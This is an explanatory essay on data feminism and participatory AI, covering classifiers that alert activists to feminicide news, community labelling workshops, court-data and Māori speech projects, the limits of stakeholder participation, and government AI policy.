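Activists' lists are still useful for checking official ones. Suppose the state lists 80 killings, activists list 100, and 60 appear on both lists. The activists found 60 of the state's 80, or three-quarters. If they also found three-quarters of all killings, the total is 100 ÷ 0.75, or about 133, although the two lists together contain only 120. The real total is probably higher, because a widely publicized killing is more likely to appear on both lists.

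### A classifier that leaves the decision to people

The project's researchers first interviewed ten groups, for 77 to 115 minutes each, and then worked with two of the groups to design two tools. One is a browser extension that highlights names, places and dates in an article. The other emails activists articles that may report a feminicide.

A classifier chooses those articles. Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, explains that researchers and activists labelled examples as relevant or irrelevant and used them to train a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. It adds up weighted features of the text to get a total, z, and converts that into a probability:

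p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

By default, the system keeps an article if p is above 0.75. Activists who would rather read more irrelevant articles than miss a case could use a lower threshold.

In a test on 74 articles, the model found 93% of those about feminicide and classified 81% of all the articles correctly. It made 14 mistakes, of which at most five were missed feminicides and at least nine were false alarms. False alarms are better for activists than missed cases, because they can delete an irrelevant article but can't record a case they never see. The test was small, though, and real news contains a much lower share of relevant articles.

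*News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, describes the full system, which searches tens of thousands of news sources every day, scores the articles and groups those that seem to describe the same killing. Activists had asked for the grouping because reading about the same death over and over was exhausting. For Women Count USA, the search matched about 15,000 stories a day, and the classifier kept roughly 140 of them (0.94%). For Mumalá, an Argentine group, the classifier kept roughly 70 of about 800 (9%). The default English and Spanish models were each trained on only about 400 labelled articles.

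The activists rejected full automation, so people still read the articles and decide what to record. D'Ignazio (2021) lists design principles that explain this choice. Tools should make the work easier, but activists know how to detect and verify cases in their own area, and groups define feminicide differently. An article may also describe a killing as a lovers' quarrel, so somebody has to question the journalist's account. Many groups want to remember the women as well as count them, and a database compiled without anyone reading about the women would serve that purpose poorly.

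### The groups the first model failed

Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in 2021. Each week they rated, from 1 to 5, whether the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing. The average rating was 3.86 among groups that tracked all feminicides. It was 2.83 for a group that tracked killings of Black women, 2.75 for one that tracked deaths of Black women involving police, and 2.55 for one that tracked missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. These three groups, all in the United States, sometimes received no relevant articles, or so many irrelevant ones that the tool slowed them down.

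Dogan suggests that the training examples may have included too few articles about Black and Indigenous women, that journalists write about these women differently, and that many of their deaths never reach the news. Even without these problems, a group with a narrower focus needs fewer of the articles that a general model finds, which could explain some of the difference.

*Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team and activists built new datasets and models for specific groups of women. They collected and labelled articles in several rounds, each targeting the model's weaknesses, and activists helped evaluate the results. In one design, a first model flags articles about police violence, and a second, trained only on such articles, flags feminicides among them.

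The table uses invented numbers to show the trade-off. Out of 10,000 stories, 100 report feminicides, including ten by police, and another 200 report other police violence. The general model catches 90% of feminicides and wrongly keeps 5% of other stories. In the combined design, the first model catches 90% of the stories about police violence and wrongly keeps 2% of the rest. The second model catches 90% of the police feminicides that reach it and wrongly keeps 10% of the other stories it receives.

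| Model and what the group tracks | Alerts | Relevant alerts | Share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, all feminicides | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| General model, police feminicides | 585 | 9 | 1.5% |
| Combined models, police feminicides | 46 | 8 | 18% |

The combined models spare activists more than 500 irrelevant articles but miss one more case, because a story has to pass both models. They also need their own labelled examples and someone to maintain them. In early tests with activist groups, Bhargava and colleagues found that the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one.

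A classifier can't find a death that nobody reported, and it can't easily find one that appeared only on Facebook, by text message or in a PDF, which is how some Black and Indigenous media publish. Dogan concludes that participation can't fully prevent a model from failing people who face several kinds of disadvantage. The pilot supports that conclusion, but it also shows that participation was useful, because the activists' weekly ratings revealed a failure that the overall accuracy figure would not have shown.

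The system grew from those seven groups to 26, with almost 100 searches and about 100,000 stories a day. In one weekly survey, Wilcox reported finding 38 cases "from sources I had never seen before". This is good evidence that the tool was useful to her, but nobody tested how many of those cases she would have found without it. Finding more cases also means reading about more deaths, so spending less time searching doesn't necessarily make the work less painful.

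Ars Electronica, an Austrian arts organisation, gave the project an honorary mention and lists contributing groups in Argentina, Spain, Brazil and Kenya. Northeastern University's Counterdata Network now adapts the approach for other communities.

### Labelling the news together

In December 2024, the collaboration began working on how journalists write about these killings. The researchers wanted to know whether technology could encourage better reporting, and whether that technology should involve AI at all. *Reimagining Data Work* describes the dataset-building workshops they held with 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries.

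| Stage | People | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop in English, Spanish and Portuguese, December 2024 | 50 | None |
| Spanish workshop, May 2025 | 31 | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| English workshop, July 2025 | 14 | $60, or $100 for leading a group |
| Labelling articles individually, up to October 2025 | 28 | $40, plus $50 to $150 for larger numbers of articles |

The researchers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices from existing guidelines. Good practices included giving a helpline number and using active sentences such as "he killed his wife". Bad ones included blaming the victim and quoting a neighbour who calls the killer a good father. Participants labelled articles in small groups, discussed them and proposed changes to the list. They added photographs to the task, along with grammar that hides who did the killing. When one facilitator showed a group an article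 the team had already labelled, the participants found six more problems.

Participants found it harder to agree on a single list for everyone. In translation, the English phrase "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional*, a term long used to excuse feminicide. Participants disagreed about whether an article should give the exact location of a killing. Guidelines also conflict over naming the victim, which honours her memory in some places and violates her family's privacy or a cultural taboo in others.

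### "Bounding" context and "tactical consensus"

The researchers responded by "bounding" the context, or limiting how many settings one set of labels has to cover. They held separate workshops by language and grouped people by country or region. In the Spanish workshop, Mexican participants drew on what they knew about the stigma of sex work to propose categories for how journalists humanise killers. Another group explained that in parts of the Caribbean, mentioning machete blows can mark the people involved as poor, so a detail that looks factual can be prejudicial.

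The aim was "tactical consensus", a practical agreement that people negotiate for a particular place and purpose so they can label a dataset consistently. A Latin American group might agree to mark whether an article uses the legal term for feminicide, without claiming that journalists everywhere should use it. Participants can still disagree about the larger question.

This worked better in Spanish than in English. Most of the Spanish speakers came from Latin America, while the English workshop had participants from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, many of whom spoke English as a second language. The researchers think the English group was too diverse for a shared list to reflect anyone's context well. That is plausible, but the English workshop also had fewer than half as many people, so the effects of size and diversity can't be separated by comparing the two. Nearly everyone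 involved also shared feminist commitments. A newspaper's editors might not, and the method doesn't include a way to reach agreement with them.

Agreement can also hide a minority view. The researchers avoided majority votes for this reason, and suggested that software could record disagreements and people's reasons. Two participants later offered to study the disagreements in the dataset.

The study's evidence is about the process. It doesn't compare these labels with labels from ordinary online workers or test a finished tool for journalists. In the feedback survey, participants rated what they had learned at 4.6 out of 5 on average. Some worried that AI would make stories more alike or introduce false information. One hoped that building the dataset would teach people enough to make the AI tool unnecessary.

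### Paying people without buying their time

The researchers didn't want to rely on unpaid activists, because only people who could afford to work for free would take part. But they didn't want to treat participants as suppliers of labels either. So they paid everyone who labelled articles individually a base amount, with more for larger contributions. They also thanked people by name in the paper and are considering training and mentoring.

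Under this arrangement, someone who labelled one article earned $40, while someone who labelled 60 earned at most $190, or about $3.17 an article. A flat rate per article would have paid those who labelled the most more fairly for their output, but it would have encouraged them to rush through accounts of murder. An hourly rate might have solved both problems, although someone would have had to track the hours.

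The researchers considered asking participants how to set the pay, but decided against it because the budget and university rules left little to discuss. So participants had a say over the labels but not over their pay. Some payments arrived late, and researchers had to advance funds themselves. Feedback on pay was mostly positive, though people may not complain to researchers they like and hope to work with again.

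The workshops also gave participants ways to share the emotional burden, including a group chat, weekly video calls and encouragement to take breaks. They could choose how much to do, and many stopped before the individual labelling. The 28 people who continued labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 434 labelled copies in all. The researchers acknowledge that a small team could have written the instructions itself and bought the labels online in a week.

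*The Uli Dataset* (2023) describes a similar project on online abuse, in which activists and researchers defined abuse and labelled the data. The paper notes that the dataset covers only abuse visible in text, since a dataset can't record everything that makes a message threatening to a particular woman.

### Court rulings, a language and taxi fares

AymurAI gathers data on gender-based violence from court rulings, which activists can't easily access. DataGénero, an Argentine feminist non-profit, designed the software to remove personal details from the rulings and extract the data so that courts can publish it. According to A+ Alliance's *Incubating Feminist AI* (2025), a judge and staff at Criminal Court 10 in Buenos Aires worked with DataGénero on the prototype.

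The city's judicial council has since published two manuals for court staff, *Manual de uso de AymurAI por servidores* (2025) and *Manual de uso AymurAI V2.0* (2026). The manuals are decent evidence that AymurAI has become more than a pilot, but they don't show how many rulings staff process or whether anyone uses the data to change policy. The 2026 manual presents the software mainly as a way to improve efficiency and open justice. Courts may have adopted a feminist project because it saves them work, which isn't a bad reason if they also publish the data.

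Court rulings cover only violence that somebody reported and prosecutors pursued. An early announcement, A+ Alliance's *Aymur AI*, said the data could help machine learning identify patterns that may lead to feminicide. A model trained on rulings would miss women who never went to the police, so this use would need other data as well. CIPPEC's *IA en el sistema judicial* (2026), a study by an Argentine policy institute, found that AI can improve anonymisation and statistics in courts with reliable data and effective human supervision, but tends to worsen existing problems in courts without them.

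Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, leads the speech-recognition work that Klein and D'Ignazio praise. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2022 that about 2,500 people had recorded about 310 hours of Māori in ten days, and that Te Hiku used the recordings to build software with 86% accuracy. Te Hiku keeps the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which allows only uses that benefit Māori. The licence doesn't cover recordings elsewhere, and when OpenAI released a speech model that also handled Māori, people at Te Hiku objected that the company had used Māori speech from the web without permission.

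Ride-hail drivers can't record their own data so easily, because companies such as Uber hold most of it. The former Uber driver James Farrar founded Worker Info Exchange, the British data pool that Klein and D'Ignazio also mention, to help drivers use their legal right to request their records. In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford analysed about 1.5 million trips by 258 British drivers. They found that Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29% after it introduced a new pricing algorithm, a pattern no driver could have found from their own fares alone. The drivers were volunteers, so they may not represent all drivers.

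### Which power moved?

The projects gave people power over different things, and in every case somebody else kept an important part of it.

| Project | Who runs and pays for it | What the people involved gained | What others kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminicide alerts | Researchers at MIT and Northeastern University, on their own servers | Activists choose what to search for and what counts as a case | Researchers control the servers, and states the official count |
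| News workshops | University researchers, with support from Brown University's Pembroke Center | Participants changed the labels and supplied articles | Researchers set the budget and pay |
| AymurAI | DataGénero develops it and courts use it, with money first from the A+ Alliance's network and then from the McGovern Foundation | Feminists helped decide what courts extract from rulings | Courts hold the rulings and decide what to publish |
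| Māori speech recognition | Te Hiku Media, with government research money | A Māori organisation controls the recordings and the model | Large companies can train on other recordings |
| Drivers' data | Worker Info Exchange, with grants from foundations | Drivers can check how a company pays them | The company sets the pay |

Te Hiku comes closest to Monroe-White's definition of emancipatory data science, because a Māori organisation decides why and how to collect the data and owns what it builds. The feminicide alerts gave activists more power over questions and labels, but activists depend on researchers to keep the system running. Drivers gained knowledge that they can use in court or in negotiations. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hail company, to tell drivers more about automated decisions, but learning how an algorithm cuts their pay does not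 in itself increase what drivers earn.

Public decisions changed the least. Protests such as Argentina's Ni Una Menos ("not one woman less") have contributed to laws and national plans against violence, according to D'Ignazio and colleagues. Activists' data may have made those protests more persuasive, but the studies of the alert system and the workshops don't show that either changed an official count or a law.

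### When the grant or the service ends

Small projects can fail for reasons unrelated to their politics. Media Cloud, the academic news archive that supplied much of the alert system's news, had serious outages in late 2021 and early 2022. The alerts stopped delivering its articles for more than three months, and groups used the system less. Bhargava and colleagues also worry about who will own and govern the system in the long term if it stays in a university, where staff move on and grants end.

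The system already depends partly on companies, since it also uses Google Alerts and a paid news service. A large language model from 2026 could probably sort these articles better than a logistic regression trained on 400 examples, and activists could test one on the articles they have already labelled. But they would depend on another company, which could raise its price, change the model without warning or refuse to process descriptions of violence. An open-weight model would reduce that risk, though somebody would have to run it. A better model also wouldn't find deaths that journalists don't report, because it would only sort published articles.

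### A network, and perhaps a stack

Several of these projects belong to wider networks. The A+ Alliance, a coalition of activists and technologists, launched the Feminist AI Research Network in 2020 with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre. The network funds ideas in stages, from paper to prototype to pilot. Of the 18 projects that A+ Alliance lists from 2021 to 2024, nine produced only papers, four led to plans for a prototype and five reached a pilot. Besides AymurAI, the pilots include a safety app for women on public transport in Manila and E.D.I.A., an Argentine tool that lets people without programming skills look for stereotypes in language software. The E.D.I.A. team planned to train 500 secondary-school teachers to use it.

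A project that ends with a paper hasn't necessarily failed, since research can show that a tool isn't worth building. But the Alliance mostly reports what the projects produced, such as publications, awards and simulations with the police in Manila. These outputs don't show whether women's journeys became safer.

The network's Latin American hub is at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico. The region's feminist AI researchers met in Rio de Janeiro in October 2025, and El Salto's *Contra la lógica de Silicon Valley, inteligencia artificial feminista* (2026) presents their work as proof that people can develop technology by and for communities. Their work includes a guide based on the experience of people who work with technology in the region. Guerra says in *Towards a feminist framework for AI development* that no framework can guarantee a fair system.

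Some advocates think community datasets and apps aren't enough. In *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines*, published by Bot Populi in October 2026, Aditi Pillai argued for a feminist AI "stack" for the Global South. Pillai's stack covers all the layers a system needs, including energy grids, computing hardware, cloud services, and intellectual property and trade law. Pillai recalls that when someone asked Alison Adam how a feminist would design a fighter plane, Adam first wanted to reply that feminists don't design them. Adam saw that this answer gives up on the political project where people can't realistically refuse. Pillai thinks the same is true of AI infrastructure in poorer countries.

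The stack is still a proposal. The pilots the A+ Alliance supported are tools and courses, and none gives a community its own data centre or power supply. Even Te Hiku has trained its models with Nvidia's chips and software. Few activist groups could pay for the lower layers, so governments or regional bodies would probably have to. That would reduce dependence on foreign companies, but a government that owned the servers could also cut off activists who count killings it would rather ignore.

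## Has participation shifted power in organisations and governments?

The activists who count feminicides decide for themselves how to define a case. Most people affected by a data system have no data project of their own, and they take part only if a company, university or government asks them to. Organisations use the word "participation" for anything from a five-minute survey to community ownership, and in some of these arrangements the same people still make every decision.

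### From answering a survey to owning the system

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examine how much say participants in AI design really get. They distinguish four modes, in which designers consult people, include them in particular design choices, collaborate with them on the design, or let them own the process. The table applies a similar scale to an imaginary city that wants software to pick which rental buildings its inspectors visit first.

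| Level | What tenants do | What the city still decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Answer questions about repairs | Everything, including whether to use the answers |
| Co-design | Help choose the warning signs and test the software | What the software is for, and whether to launch it |
| Shared decision | Vote on the purpose, the data and the launch, and can block any of them | How many inspectors to employ |
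| Ownership | Control the data and the software, and let the city use them on agreed terms | Whether to act on the results |

Consultation and co-design don't meet Monroe-White's standard for emancipatory data science, because the city has already chosen the purpose. Shared decision-making meets it only if the tenants can block a plan, which two tenants on a committee of ten can't do. Ownership comes closest to meeting the standard. *Participatory AI* (2025), which draws on the Scandinavian tradition of designing technology with the workers who use it, adds that owners should have a claim to the value created from their data and expertise.

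Owning a system may not give people the power they need. In *Disentangling the Power Dynamics in Participatory Data Physicalisation*, Cazacu, Panagiotidou and colleagues (2025) reviewed 23 projects in which people built physical displays of data together. Like Waelen, they distinguish power to do something from power over other people. Food bank volunteers who design displays of warehouse activity gain the power to plan deliveries. Teachers who design classroom technology in a workshop gain skills too, but they still depend on decisions by the organisations that run their schools. Similarly, tenants who owned the city's software would still be unable to send out an inspector.

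The lower levels of participation can still be useful. A survey might reveal that tenants don't report broken boilers because they fear eviction, in which case software trained on complaints would send inspectors to the wrong buildings. A tenant with two jobs may also prefer a short survey to a monthly meeting.

### Who gets invited, and when

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with what developers do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the United Nations, the White House and Amnesty International. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving outsiders, in part to rebalance decision-making power. The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

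Only 11% of those surveyed said they involved outsiders to give agency to the people a system affects. The most common reason, at 58%, was to understand what people needed. Although 28% said their system affected the general public, just 4% had involved the public, so at most one in seven of those whose systems affected the public had involved it. Outsiders mostly tried out prototypes or tested whether a product was easy to use, after managers had settled its purpose. None of the ten interviewees had chosen a system's objective together with its users or anyone else it affected. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

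Kallina and colleagues also found no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether developers involved that group. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 4% of 130 is about five people. Most of the sample came from a paid online panel, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry. The interviewees volunteered to talk about involving outsiders, so they probably care about it more than their colleagues do.

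University projects have a similar record. In the 80 research papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed, most teams involved outsiders without letting them influence the main objectives. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 projects found their participants. Researchers or developers usually did the recruiting, and they mostly recruited people who would use the system or label its data. One team building a tool for healthcare workers left out patients, whose connection to the tool was less direct.

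A larger review seems to point the other way. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) collected 131 participatory AI projects from public documents available up to early 2026. The largest group, 39 projects, was community-led. Another 26 used co-design, 22 involved people in governance, and only six were public consultations. People helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in nine.

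The difference comes largely from what each team counted. Mushkani admitted a project only if documents showed that affected people or front-line workers had a way to influence decisions. This rule excludes most of the product testing in Kallina's survey, so a collection built on it will contain few weak consultations. Kim and colleagues included data labelling, and in their collection people most often took part in building datasets or monitoring finished systems. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and 64 of the 131 projects are in the United States, Britain or Canada.

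Mushkani warns against treating the counts as estimates of how common each kind of participation is. The counts show that some community-led projects exist, but they don't measure how often participants changed a decision that someone else wanted to make.

### What community organisations got from AI partnerships

Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024), in *Come to us first*, sought the views of organisations that "AI for social good" projects are supposed to help. The team, which included D'Ignazio, used data feminism to frame its questions. They contacted 50 organisations and interviewed 16 people about 14 projects, in fields such as farming, public health and aid to refugees. The organisations' partners were universities, companies, volunteers and short fellowship programmes.

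Only two of the 14 projects reached real-world use. Funders often decided what a project would be. In one case, a technology company offered an organisation three months of help and chose which of the organisation's ideas to pursue, passing over the one it most wanted. The students who built the model published a paper about it, but then the money ran out and nobody used it. A manager on another project, a platform for humanitarian data, said that "we end up building this platform for the funder".

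The organisations did a lot of the work. One took about a thousand grass measurements in the field to train a model to judge grassland from satellite data. A government employee in Chile told a student team that their model's accuracy of over 90% looked suspicious, since a model can score well by fitting its training examples too closely. Even so, an organisation that works on Indigenous languages considered naming its university partner to lead a funding bid, because universities usually won the money.

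The interviewees wanted technologists to come to them before choosing a project, share leadership with them and train their staff. Lin and colleagues point out that technologists did all three in both of the successful projects. One of these projects used a simple linear regression, so the organisation did not need highly trained analysts.

Two successes are too few to show what caused them. According to the paper's classification, the organisations had started seven of the 14 projects, including both successes. If it made no difference who started a project, the chance of both successes being among those seven would be 7/14 × 6/13, or about 23%. An organisation can also run out of money for a project it started. Five of the seven hadn't reached use, although some of the 14 projects were unfinished at the time.

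The "community organisations" also included government and international agencies. One of the two successful tools helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. Putting such organisations in charge would take power from technologists and funders, but it wouldn't necessarily give any to farmers, refugees or voters, whom the researchers didn't interview.

Advocacy groups face some of the same pressure when they handle their own data. In 2023 Shiva Darian and colleagues applied data feminism to this work in *Enacting Data Feminism in Advocacy Data Work*. Lin and colleagues cite it among research showing that such groups use data to amplify marginalised voices and to win over policymakers and funders, and that they can end up collecting data with those audiences in mind. When a group collects whatever its funder wants to see, the funder decides what is measured, even though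 the group holds the data.

### Why participation is not a design fix

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* that running better workshops won't be enough to address these findings. They warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a product look legitimate while exploiting their work or ignoring what they say.

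Sloane and colleagues point out that machine learning already depends on the participation of huge numbers of people, most of whom never agreed to it. Google Maps predicts traffic from the movements of drivers who use it, and people who pick out photographs to prove they aren't robots also label those photographs. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work", and think companies should ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay people who choose to contribute. They also describe "participation as consultation", which is brief and usually top-down, and "participation as justice", a long partnership that benefits both sides. They include data feminism in the last category.

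Their main argument is that the cost of working with residents grows with each new city, while copying software costs almost nothing. Suppose a company spends $40,000 working with residents in each city that buys its software. Five cities would cost $200,000, but 500 would cost $20 million. The company therefore has a strong reason to work closely with residents only in the first city and sell the result to the other 499. People in those cities then get a product designed around somebody else's needs, which the company may still advertise as participatory.

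Scale can also spread benefits. When Obermeyer's team and the manufacturer corrected the health algorithm's label, the change could help patients in every hospital that used the product, without a partnership in each one. Local participation matters most when the right answer varies by place, or when people disagree about whether to use the system at all.

Sloane and colleagues write that in a corporate setting "design justice can almost be seen as an oxymoron". Their argument about cost supports the weaker claim that companies are unlikely to share decisions voluntarily. Unions and legislatures can force them to, as the American screenwriters' strike showed.

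### What general-purpose models change

Participation is easier to organise when a system has one purpose. If a hospital wants software to schedule operations, it can find the patients and nurses involved. A foundation model, such as GPT-4, is a large general-purpose model that other people adapt for thousands of uses, so its developer can't identify everyone it will affect.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) examined how developers had sought outside views on these models. In the most common method, paid workers compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. The workers adjust an existing model according to the developer's standards. In red teaming, outside experts try to make a model misbehave, and the developer decides what to do about their findings.

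Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI was a more ambitious experiment. A representative sample of about 1,000 American adults voted on principles for a model to follow and could propose their own. Anthropic then trained a model on the principles that won broad agreement and left out more divisive ones, such as those on whether AI should put the individual or the collective good first. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it excludes the questions on which people most need a fair way to decide. The participants also had no say in whether to build the model, what other data to train it on or who could use it.

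Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit to how far affected communities can shape a model meant for everyone. One reason is that a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share that control. The other is that people's experience helps them judge a specific use of AI much more than a general model, which would be true even if a public body controlled the model. A teacher can say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom, but her experience gives her much less to go on in deciding whether AI in general should prioritise respect over clarity.

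They therefore suggest that people intervene closer to the point of use. They propose a middle layer between the general model and the finished product, called the "subfloor", run by organisations such as charities, unions or local governments. In their healthcare example, patient groups pool recordings of different accents and dialects to improve software that transcribes medical appointments. Each clinic and its patients then decide together whether to use the software. In a journalism example, a union negotiates on behalf of writers whose work companies want for training, which also gives the writers some influence over the general model.

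The examples are hypothetical, though the researchers discussed each one with an expert in the field. The patient groups would still inherit the underlying model's faults, and even with an open-weight model they couldn't undo the choices made in training it. Governments could regulate those choices. Some have begun to ask who gains and loses from their own policies.

### Feminist analysis inside government

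Canada's government committed in 1995 to analysing how its policies affect women and men. Under what it now calls Gender-based Analysis Plus, officials also consider differences such as race, age, disability and income. They ask who has the problem a policy is meant to solve, look for data on each group, adjust the proposal and monitor the results. For example, if an analyst notices that single parents keep dropping out of a retraining course that runs from nine to five, the government could pay for childcare.

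The method has much in common with intersectional feminism, but officials carry out the analysis and ministers decide what to do with it. The single parents may never know that anyone considered them. By 2022, after more than 25 years, there was better evidence that officials did the analysis than that it changed people's lives. Canada's Auditor General examined the system in 2009, 2015 and 2022, and the last audit found that old problems persisted, including gaps in data and staff capacity, and that the government still knew too little about what the analysis achieved for different groups.

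The Advancing Data Justice project tried to give governments practical advice. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain ran it with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and produced separate guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. Its six guiding priorities are power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. Twelve partner organisations, including Internet Bolivia and Open Data China, contributed research. The project's literature review, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), calls data feminism a "very strong foundation" for understanding how past discrimination gets into data, but adds that mainstream discussions of fairness often leave out feminist work.

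One case in *Data Justice Stories* shows what policymakers could learn from these priorities. The Indian state of Karnataka put its land records into a public database called Bhoomi. Critics say this disadvantaged Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Many Dalits have long-standing land claims based on local history instead of official documents, and a database with no place for that history makes their claims easier to dismiss. A government that took "knowledge" seriously would work with Dalits to decide what counts as proof of a claim before designing the database.

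No government has to follow this advice. The case collection carries a notice that it reflects its authors' opinions and not necessarily those of the partnership or its members.

Feminist groups have also tried to influence international rules. On 6 July 2026 the Gender in Digital Coalition published principles for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process. The Association for Progressive Communications' announcement, *Feminist guiding principles and commitments for global AI governance*, asks what indicators and accountability mechanisms would make governments' commitments "meaningful in practice". Two earlier UN processes had already affirmed gender equality in digital policy, so the coalition is pressing for ways to measure whether governments act on it.

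In April the coalition and the UN Population Fund had held a consultation to get gender into the Dialogue's outcome documents. This is good evidence that feminist groups had access to the process. But it counts as consultation on the scale used for the tenants, because governments control the final text and what they do afterwards.

### Did data feminism change Brazilian law?

In *Como o feminismo de dados está mudando a tecnologia e as leis*, an article for the Brazilian newspaper Gazeta do Povo, Godoy (2026) reports that data feminism is already shaping the country's laws. Godoy's evidence is a bill to regulate AI that reached the Senate. The bill aims to prevent discrimination by race and gender by requiring companies to explain how their systems make decisions.

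A bill may never become law, and many people want companies to explain their decisions without having read any feminist theory. European data protection law had given people rights over some automated decisions since 2018. To make a convincing case for influence, Godoy would need more specific evidence, such as a clause that data feminists proposed or a drafter who relied on their work, but offers neither.

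Godoy also reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon took up the ideas partly as an image strategy, using phrases such as "responsible AI" and "data diversity". Some feminists are also sceptical. According to the headline of a 2026 bianet interview with the feminist scholar Neda Atanasoski, more diverse datasets don't make AI feminist or antiracist. Better representation can reduce errors, as *Gender Shades* suggested, but the same company may still decide what the software is for.

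### The American rules against "woke AI"

The United States has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, told federal agencies to guard against discrimination. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That July he signed another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral.

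The order treats "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology that threatens reliable AI, and lists intersectionality, unconscious bias and systemic racism among that ideology's concepts. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The rules directly control only what the federal government buys, but a company might prefer to train one model for all its customers.

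Supporters of neutrality have a serious argument. People of every political view pay for public agencies and depend on them, and they can't choose a different one. If an agency's software treats a disputed theory of racism as settled fact, the state has taken a side in an argument among its citizens. Some attempts to make AI more inclusive have also made it less accurate. One example in the order is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers, which a feminist historian would also have good reason to object to.

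Critics answer that a model can't avoid defaults. If a user asks for a story about a nurse, the model has to give the nurse a sex or avoid mentioning it. It could match the share of nurses who are women, choose each sex half the time or copy whatever is most common in its training data, and someone has to decide which. Critics can also point out that the order singles out one set of ideas as ideology. A contractor who wants to keep a federal customer might stop testing for racial bias in case an official considers the test political.

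That fear may be justified, but the order doesn't require such caution. It also condemns suppressing or distorting facts about race and sex, so a company could reasonably argue that a commitment to truth means running audits like the one by Obermeyer's team. Much depends on how officials interpret "ideological".

They could make it more precise by testing models on matched questions. A tester might ask for the best case for and against affirmative action, then have supporters and opponents rate both answers. This would catch a model that argues well for only one side, but it wouldn't settle what sex the nurse should be. Godoy reports critics' complaint that engineers can't easily turn "social justice" into a rule they can test, but "neutrality" has the same problem.

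The change of policy mattered a good deal to the companies that sell to the government, but it did much less to change who makes decisions. Neither president gave benefit claimants a veto over the software that assesses them.

### Putting participation into the contract

Both sides in this dispute could agree that a large buyer can influence what it buys. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that people should have a say when a city commissions and purchases a system, because participation tends to feel token once others have fixed the objectives and the data. It recommends enforceable rights for residents rather than optional invitations, and warns that participation needs money for training, translation and pay. A city's contract could withhold the supplier's final payment until a residents' panel has approved the system's purpose and test results.

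Researchers could measure whether a residents' advisory panel had any power by checking whether the systems it opposed were the ones dropped. Suppose a city dropped three of 20 proposed systems in the year before it set up a panel. The next year, the panel objected to eight of 20 proposals and the city again dropped three, all of them among the eight. With a veto, the panel would have stopped all eight. If the city had chosen the three at random, the chance that the panel had opposed them all would be 8/20 × 7/19 × 6/18, or about 5%. The panel may therefore have influenced which systems the city dropped, even though the total didn't change, but residents and officials might simply have noticed the same faults.
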